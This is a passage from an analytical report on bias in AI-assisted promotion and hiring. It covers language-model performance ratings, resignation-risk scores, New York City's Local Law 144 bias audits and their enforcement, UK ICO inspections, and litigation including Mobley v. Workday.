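Assignments may matter more, because they give people the achievements that managers later reward. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025), in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, examined more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that the choice of project leaders was crucial to explaining why women won fewer early-career promotions. Male supervisors favoured male bankers, although women wanted to lead projects as much as men did. Much of the gap disappeared after a new chief executive arrived. A model that scores employees on the projects they have led would rate women lower because they had fewer chances to lead.

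Willingness to move can have a similar effect. At the retailer, women were 62% less likely than men to get a promotion in another state, but only 10% less likely to get one in the same state. A model trained on both kinds of promotion without distinguishing them could rate women as poor candidates for jobs that require no move.

The evidence is especially thin for measures drawn from email and chat. A count of contacts may favour people with better access to senior colleagues, and Benson and colleagues cite research suggesting that women often have less of this access. A language model might instead identify people whom managers overlook. International Business Times UK's *Gemini AI Picked a Silent High Performer for Promotion, Sergey Brin Says* reports that Google's co-founder asked Gemini who in a work chat should be promoted. Gemini chose a quiet junior engineer, a woman whose code contributions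 had won praise. This is one anecdote, and such a method would miss anyone whose best work happened outside the chat.

Leave can also lower ratings. The retailer's figures imply that each month of past leave was associated with a potential rating about 0.02 points lower. Bias Interrupters' *Tools for Performance Evaluations* (2024) advises employers to check whether ratings fall after parental leave or a switch to flexible work. If they do, a model with access to absence or part-time records can learn the same penalty. Data-protection law may restrict the use of these records.

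### Language models as reviewers

An employer could replace a manager's rating with one from a language model, but the result depends on what the model has to judge. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to sort the chief executives of S&P 500 companies into five equal groups by performance. The model put only 0.2% of them in the lowest group. When it rated five executives at a time, that share rose to 0.8%. Human managers also tend to avoid the lowest ratings.

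The model did much better when it had a measurable task to assess. Workers had typed text from images on ten pages, and the model saw one page's score and the average for all workers, 42.5%. Its ratings closely followed this formula:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

For a page with 30% correct, the rating is 36. This is sensible because one page is an unreliable sample, so the worker's true score is probably closer to the average. Human raters gave about 10 extra points when they knew the rating would determine a bonus, but the model did not. The model's average error was 9 points smaller than theirs when no bonus was at stake and 13 points smaller when one was.

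Few promotion decisions have such a clear correct answer, and the experiment did not compare ratings by sex or race. To test a model on ordinary written work, an employer could follow *From Text to Insight* (2026), which used the consensus of outside experts as its benchmark for 744 pieces of work. Using a consensus avoids treating one supervisor's opinion as the correct answer.

Language models may also have different biases from managers. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tested leaned towards female managers when judging statements about leadership, whereas the retailer's potential ratings favoured men. But opinions about men and women in general may not carry over to reviews of particular employees. Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback*, an early test of written feedback, found similar results more than 80% of the time when prompts differed only in the employee's gender. That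 is another vendor's claim, and it may not apply to current models.

### Resignation-risk scores

*Mitigating Attrition* (Vijayan, 2025) describes a model that predicts resignations using data from several HR systems. The model uses LightGBM, a program that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. An analyst then calibrates the scores to match actual resignation rates. SHAP values show how much each field raised or lowered a person's score, but they can't show whether changing a field, such as pay, would persuade that person to stay.

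High reported accuracy in predicting resignations may mean little, because most employees stay. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) compared automated model-building tools on an IBM dataset of 1,470 employees, of whom about 16% left. Predicting that nobody will leave would be 84% accurate. Suppose a model applied to 1,000 similar employees flags 96 of the 160 leavers and 84 of the 840 stayers. It finds 60% of the leavers, but its accuracy is about 85%, barely higher than predicting that nobody will leave, and almost half the people it flags stay.

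The tools produced different results from the same records. The share of employees flagged differed between men and women by 1.2 percentage points with AutoGluon and 5.1 with Dataiku. RapidMiner missed most leavers. The dataset has only about 235 leavers, so some of these differences may be due to chance. It is also fictional, so researchers can use it to test software but not to learn why real people resign.

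Managers at the retailer rated each employee's "risk of loss", a human version of such a score. Within a year, 34.7% of employees rated high had left, compared with 24.9% of those rated moderate and 20.5% of those rated low. The ratings were informative, but about two-thirds of the employees rated high stayed.

High-risk employees were also promoted more often than low-risk colleagues with the same performance and potential ratings. Their annual promotion rate was 4.3 percentage points higher under male managers and 2.8 points higher under female managers. Their later performance was no better. Managers were probably promoting them to keep them, although the records can't prove it.

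This practice would favour men, who had higher risk ratings. When the company passed over top performers for promotion, men's exit rate rose 40% above its usual level, while women's rose by at most 1.5%. However, risk ratings explain only 12–14% of the gender gap in potential ratings. Benson, Li and Shue (2025), in *Data and Code for: “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, name stereotyping as the other main mechanism.

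Managers who instead deny training to high-risk employees may give them another reason to leave. Either response can distort the next model's predictions. Suppose 35 of 100 high-risk employees would leave, but pay rises persuade 15 of them to stay. The records show only 20 departures, so a model trained on them may no longer rate such employees as high-risk. The employer could test whether pay rises work by choosing at random which flagged employees receive them.

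*Employee Turnover Prediction* suggests that recruiters and sites such as LinkedIn could also use its model. The model accounts for competitors and for departures spreading among colleagues, so an employee's predicted risk of leaving could rise because a colleague resigned.

### Using the records to find gaps

Employers can also use personnel records to look for unfairness, but the result depends on whom they compare. At the retailer, the pay gap between men and women was about 12% overall and 3.7% between people at the same job level. A pay-equity audit that compared only people in similar jobs would miss the roughly 70% of the gap that came from women holding lower-level jobs.

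Promotion audits can have the same problem. Bias Interrupters recommends checking whether the same performance rating leads to the same promotion rate in each group, with separate figures for each supervisor and department. The retailer's figures imply that about 17% of top-performing men and 14% of top-performing women were promoted each year. If an auditor compared only people who also had equal potential ratings, much of that gap would disappear from the results, even though biased potential ratings helped cause it.

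Identifying a gap does not by itself close it. Bias Interrupters says it sharply reduced documented racial and gender bias in a law firm's evaluations, but the group is describing its own experiment. The change at Bircan's financial institution followed the arrival of a new chief executive, so it is not evidence that analytics narrowed the gap.

Google built a promotion model and chose not to use it. Prasad Setty, who founded its People Analytics team, recalls in SHRM's *In First Person* that the company wanted to reduce the work of its promotion committees, groups of senior engineers who met every six months. For 30% of cases, the model could make the committee's decision with 90% accuracy. Accuracy here meant agreement with the committee, so a model that copied the committee's biases would have scored well.

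The senior engineers objected to "hid[ing] behind a black box" when colleagues asked why they had not been promoted. According to Quartz's *Google came up with a formula for deciding who gets promoted*, Google never used the model to make promotion decisions. Setty says the engineers instead wanted to train new committee members on the factors it had identified as important.

Other managers seem more willing to involve AI. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Who Deserves This Promotion?* cites a survey of 1,342 managers by Resume Builder, a résumé website, in which six in ten said they relied on AI for staff decisions and 77% said they used it to determine promotions. These can't both be shares of all the managers, so the 77% probably refers only to those who used AI. "Use" could also mean anything from drafting a justification to letting a chatbot choose whom to promote. HR departments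 may not know what managers ask a chatbot, so surveys of HR staff, such as SHRM's, could miss this use.

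## Published bias audits and official inspections

Outsiders rarely see how a tool treats an employer's real applicants and staff. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to publish figures on this. The law covers *automated employment decision tools*, software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

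Many tools fall outside New York City's bias audit law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. A computer must also have helped choose the inputs and their weights, which excludes a points system written by a person. Two employers can therefore buy the same product but only one needs an audit, because the other tells its recruiters to give the score the same weight as several other factors.

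The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

### Two formulas

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio from selection rates. For a tool that only gives scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all people in the group

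impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest group's scoring rate

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The department gives the example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". About 54% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. Among the combined groups, 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. That ratio is based on only 12 Asian women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish 0.33 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

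The median suits a tool with no fixed cut-off, but few employers advance half their applicants. As the validation studies showed, the same score gap produces a lower ratio at a higher cut-off. For two groups of equal size with the score gap found for structured interviews, the published ratio, based on the median, would be 0.83. If the cut-off were high enough that only the top tenth of the better-scoring group passed, the ratio would be 0.65.

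### How pooling can hide a gap

An auditor may combine data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data, however little, or if it has never used the tool before.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 315 of 700 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 120 of 600 (20%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.75 |
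| Pooled | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 1.00 |

Women are selected at a lower rate than men at both employers, but most women applied to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants. This cancels out the gap when the results are combined, so both employers could publish a perfect ratio.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant disparity. But at the shortlisting stage for jobs with mid-range salaries, the impact ratio by gender was 0.786. The researchers argue that such a difference between the overall result and the individual stages is typical of systems of this kind. Data from one agency can't establish that, but they do show that the problem occurs in practice.

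### What employers have published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for bias audit reports and candidate notices as a job seeker would. In autumn 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Most of these employers had hired recent Cornell graduates. The team confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

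These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring its duties. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Some notices could also have gone to applicants by email, where the students would not have seen them.

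Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a poor ratio, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while the ratio could be used as evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, but could not find out why.

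*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 116 audits, in 44 reports, that its six researchers could find up to November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. None was for a tool used only in promotion, so the law has so far produced almost no public evidence about promotion software.

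Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, because Wright's team counted individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. Three of these are 1.00 by definition, because the group with the highest rate in each set is compared with itself. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

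Some of the low ratios may therefore be due to chance in small groups. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results by race or by combined groups that included a ratio below 0.8, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets had no clear pattern.

### Missing people and invented data

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had provided it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. For each group, they imagined that all of them belonged to it and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

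lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 40 of 100 black applicants, so the published ratio of black to white selection rates is 0.80. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the true selection rate for black applicants could be from 20% to 70%, and the ratio from 0.40 to 1.40. By the same reasoning, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

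The rule also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids erratic ratios based on a handful of people. In the reports Wright's team collected, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The summary must still give the excluded group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, but a small group may never have a published impact ratio, even if the employer uses the tool for many years.

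If too few real records exist, an auditor may use test data instead, as in about 16% of the reports. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another's test data gave every group the same selection rate. With enough random scores, the impact ratios will be close to 1.00 regardless of how the tool scores real people.

Several employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, published reports on tools from HireVue, the interview software company. These reports appeared to contain results from the same analyses. The pooling rule permits this, but readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. Employers may not be renewing their audits every year. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but only 13 follow-up reports from 2024, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

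### What a published ratio leaves out

The law requires no figures on age or disability, and nearly every auditor covered only the categories it lists. An employer whose tool rejects most applicants over 50 could therefore publish excellent ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell software for these audits, also say in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the range of groups and the reliability of the data need attention.

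The audit also doesn't include anyone's job performance, so a reader can't tell whether the tool predicts it at all, or whether a low ratio reflects a useless requirement or one that the job justifies.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may exclude certain periods from the data if the report discloses this. A yearly audit is infrequent for a product built on a language model, which the vendor may update several times before the next audit.

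The published ratios have an advantage over paired-résumé experiments because most come from real applicants and can therefore reveal disparate impact. A low ratio based on a large employer's own records is a good reason to investigate. A high ratio is weaker evidence, because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them and auditors can choose much of the data.

### The Comptroller's audit

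The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

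The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has not confirmed them. All 32 companies had published an audit, because the department took their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed problems in published audits, but it does not measure how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

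The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Rejected applicants also have little basis for a complaint if they don't know that a tool was used, and employers that consider themselves exempt don't notify them.

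The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits and ask the city's technology office for help reviewing them. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting. The firm produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick's collection and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

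The department's refusal to look beyond complaints matters most for employers that publish nothing. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, whereas Wright's team had understood the law to give it no such power.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026, and the mayor gave the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools, although many of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

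Employers' duties appear unchanged. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a legal briefing from August, lists the same yearly audit, published summary and notice, and warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend Local Law 144.

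### Inspections with access to the systems

In November 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported on its audits of companies that provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed gender and ethnicity from a candidate's name instead of asking. Some suppliers had collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

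A New York audit would probably miss the effect of search filters. The city's rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so the calculation excludes people whom a recruiter filters out of a database. If a recruiter excludes every woman over a certain age from a search and then treats all applicants equally, the impact ratio will still be 1.00.

Suppliers volunteered for the ICO's audits, so the worst ones may have stayed away. The ICO was checking compliance with data-protection law, and its report did not give selection rates by group or measure how well the tools predicted performance. Its next major work on the subject, the March 2026 report on employers' use of automated decisions, examined how much humans were actually involved in those decisions.

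Academics have occasionally had even closer access to a single product. Pymetrics, an American company, scored applicants on computer games by comparing their results with those of an employer's successful staff. It said it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the source code and data, and concluded in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the software ran this test as described, which an outside auditor could not have confirmed from the published ratios alone.

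The study's independence is open to question because Pymetrics paid for the audit and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit was also narrow, because the researchers tested the company's claims about fairness between groups but not whether people who did well at the games would do well in the job.

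## Lawsuits over hiring software and the duties in law

Audits and inspections depend largely on what companies agree to show. In a US lawsuit, rejected applicants can ask the court to compel disclosure, and if they win, the court can order the defendant to change its tool. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched case over AI hiring software, the court has ruled on who can be sued and what evidence the applicants may see, but it has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

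### Proving disparate impact

Under Title VII, a disparate-impact claim goes through three stages:

1. The applicants identify a specific practice and show, usually with statistics, that it causes a significant disparity between groups. If they can't separate the elements of a decision process for analysis, they may challenge the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
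3. Even if the employer proves this, the applicants win if they show that a less harmful alternative would meet the employer's needs and the employer refuses to adopt it.

If applicants sued over the tool in the earlier example, which selected 50% of group A and 38% of group B, they would probably pass the first stage because that gap is statistically significant. The employer might respond with a validation study. The applicants could then point to a model like the one HireVue's researchers trained with a penalty on group gaps. The penalty narrowed the gaps but slightly reduced validity, so the court would have to decide whether such a model still met the employer's needs.

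Age claims are harder to win than race claims over the same hiring tool. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, but an employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It doesn't have to show business necessity, and applicants can't win simply by identifying a less harmful alternative.

### Whether a software vendor can be liable

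Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the HR software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. Software could infer his race and approximate age from his résumé, which lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically black college. He also alleges that personality tests used on the platform disadvantage people with depression or anxiety. The suit is unrelated to a German data-protection case over Workday software.

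Mobley sued Workday, the software vendor, instead of the employers. US discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday can be liable as the employers' agent if they hand over a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to its software. Federal law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

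The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows its tool will screen out everyone who attended a historically black college, but the employers who buy it don't. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors were exempt too, nobody would be liable.

The agent theory does not cover every company whose software an employer uses in hiring. In Lin's example, an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet is not an agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

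A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools had caused a disparity, partly because Mobley had failed at so many employers in different industries and some rejections had arrived in the middle of the night. That was enough for the case to continue, but it is weak statistical evidence. One person's results can't show how a tool treats a group, and an applicant with a 3% chance of success at each of 100 independent applications would have about a 5% chance of being rejected every time.

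Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, because Mobley had alleged that the company knew its tool disadvantaged a group but not that it intended this. She left open the possibility of restoring the claim if evidence of intent emerged.

### The age collective

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, in which people with similar claims can choose to join a lawsuit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A member must meet three conditions:

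- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the person automatically.

The definition excludes anyone screened only on criteria the employer chose, for the same reason as the spreadsheet example. Lin told the two sides to discuss which scores count as a recommendation.

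Workday objected that the members would have applied for different jobs with different qualifications. Lin replied that they shared the central question of whether the AI disadvantages people over 40. Because the injury they allege is having to compete on unequal terms, they can seek a change to the tool without proving they would have got the job. An individual's qualifications could still affect any claim for money.

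Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so notices might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin did not think the number justified keeping people from learning about the case. The court approved a plan to notify them in December 2025, according to a case history by Charap and Houri (2023) that was updated that month. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

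Preliminary certification has a lenient standard, and its only direct effect is that people receive a notice. After the two sides exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to reconsider and split up the collective.

### What the tools do and who decides

The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday acquired the other two, Spotlight and Fetch, when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

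The plaintiffs say these features contribute to the decision. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the AI learns to prefer similar people, according to a Reuters report relayed by Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). This would be the biased-label problem described earlier. Workday disputes the allegation about training and says its tools evaluate qualifications, not protected characteristics.

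Workday mainly argues that its customers make the decisions, because each employer chooses whether to turn the features on and its recruiters decide whom to reject. In 2025 the company told the court that it does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' chances of success. Lin pointed out that Workday's own website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and that a "low" match could count as a denied recommendation even if a person made the final choice.

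Her approach doesn't require the software to reject anyone by itself. Experiments on reviewers support her view that a recommendation can influence a decision, but they can't show how much recruiters relied on a Workday score. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's report, criticises the court for referring mostly to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The criticism matters because the three features may work differently, so evidence that one causes a disparity would not prove anything about the other two.

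### The rulings of 2026

On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Workday had argued that only existing employees can bring such claims, because Congress had considered adding applicants and failed to do so. According to HR Dive, Lin wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Bussing calls Workday's argument weak because courts and the EEOC have accepted applicants' claims for years.

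The law is less settled than Bussing's account suggests. Lin noted in the 2024 order that Workday had cited 2016 and 2019 decisions by two federal appeals courts to support the opposite view. Those decisions don't bind a court in California, but a higher court could agree with them. Workday asked to appeal immediately, and Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs could therefore win the age claim at trial and lose it on appeal.

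MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026) reports that the March ruling also left in place allegations about recruitment, promotion and retention. But all the detailed allegations so far concern applicants, so the case has produced no evidence about promotion software.

Another ruling concerned proxies for disability. In March, Lin dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer, because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected either condition. The revised complaint alleged that hiring tools can infer poor health from medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". Lin let the claim proceed on June 22, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The plaintiff still has to prove that Workday's tools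 made such inferences.

In the same ruling, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. A vendor can be liable under that law for its own conduct, even if the court does not first find its customers liable. Maatman and his co-authors at the law firm Duane Morris conclude that Californian vendors may face such claims from applicants in other states. Lin removed two additions to the complaint because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to make them. One was a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff, and the other was a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the tools to hire its own staff.

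### What the evidence can show

The plaintiffs need selection rates by group but have been unable to get much of the data from Workday, which tests its tools for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by advertising its tests in a fact sheet, but Beeler held that merely mentioning them was not enough.

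Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the company has no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some of the employers the plaintiffs had approached were telling them to get the records from Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution. But she ordered Workday to produce documents on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

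Kleinberg and colleagues' case for algorithms depends on outsiders having access, but these rulings deny the plaintiffs much of it. The records of Workday's tools are spread among hundreds of employers, and Workday's own bias tests are confidential.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a *class action* covering race, sex, age and disability. A class can include everyone who fits its definition without each person signing up, so the judge applies a stricter test than for preliminary certification of a collective. To show the scale, the plaintiffs cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. These totals include applicants whom the AI features never scored.

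Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to decertify the age collective. The company described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each Workday customer configures them separately. It also said that for most of the 15,000 people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

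Workday also criticised the plaintiffs' statistics, saying their expert had not analysed age, because the data contained no ages, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the expert's work does not yet provide the proof needed for the first stage of the age claim. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years to estimate age when identifying people to notify. An expert could try the same method but would need more of the employers' records.

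Workday's other comparison is less persuasive. The people who joined the suit reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes it harder to infer from a rejection that AI was involved, but it doesn't show that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will tend to report rejections from both kinds of employer.

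Suppose employers without the feature interview 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with it interview 10% and 6%. The impact ratio is 0.90 without the feature and 0.60 with it, but both groups of employers reject most older applicants. An analyst would need the results for younger applicants and for the older applicants who were interviewed to find the difference.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she decertifies the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, which few are likely to find worth the cost. If she certifies a class, she will have decided only that the applicants can argue their case together. Workday denies wrongdoing, and nobody has yet proved any of the discrimination claims.

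### A fixed rule and a credit-reporting claim

In a much simpler case, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup in 2022. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this had excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant reportedly discovered the rule by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger person. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle the case.

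The alleged rule needed no machine learning, although the settlement often appears in lists of AI discrimination cases. It was disparate treatment, because the software allegedly rejected people for their age and sex. A single pair of matched applications could reveal such a rule, whereas the Workday plaintiffs need data on thousands of people.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began in 2026, do not need such data because they rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights over reports that outside companies compile about them for employers. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the central question as whether AI scoring tools trigger the Act's duties. If they do, applicants could gain a right to see and dispute the information behind their scores. Because applicants would not have to prove that the scores disadvantaged any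 group, a win would not show whether the tool was fair.

### Duties under US law

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, although the law remains. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported Mobley's suit in its early stages but later took down its guidance on AI. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September.

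An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants may still sue, as the Workday plaintiffs have done. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion that such liability is unconstitutional binds the executive branch but not the courts. For now, applicants have to find their own lawyers and experts, which makes access to data more important.

Several states have meanwhile added rules of their own.

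| Rules | In force from | Main effect on employers |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | State discrimination law expressly covers automated tools, and employers must keep related records for four years |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 1, 2026 | Bans AI with a discriminatory effect and ZIP codes used as a proxy, and requires notice |
| Connecticut law | October 1, 2026 | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim |
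| California privacy regulations | January 1, 2027, for automated decisions | Notice, access to information and, in some cases, a right to opt out |
| Colorado law on automated decisions | January 1, 2027 | Notice, an explanation of unfavourable decisions, correction of data and human review |

California's civil rights regulations cover software that helps a person decide as well as software that decides alone. An employer can't avoid them by having a recruiter make the final decision, although it can avoid New York City's audit law that way. The regulations also define an agent as someone who carries out a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening, which is similar to Lin's theory in *Mobley*.

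The regulations don't require bias tests, but courts may consider whether an employer ran them, how good they were and what it did about the results. This gives companies a reason to test, but a company that keeps its results privileged, as Workday has, generally can't also present them in court as proof that its tool is fair.

The Illinois law covers discriminatory effects, intended or not, in hiring, promotion, discipline, selection for training and several other decisions. Its ban on using ZIP codes as a proxy addresses the problem that led Evolv to drop commuting distance from its model, but ZIP codes are the only proxy listed in the law. An employer that removes them could still violate the general ban if its use of college names or career gaps has a discriminatory effect.

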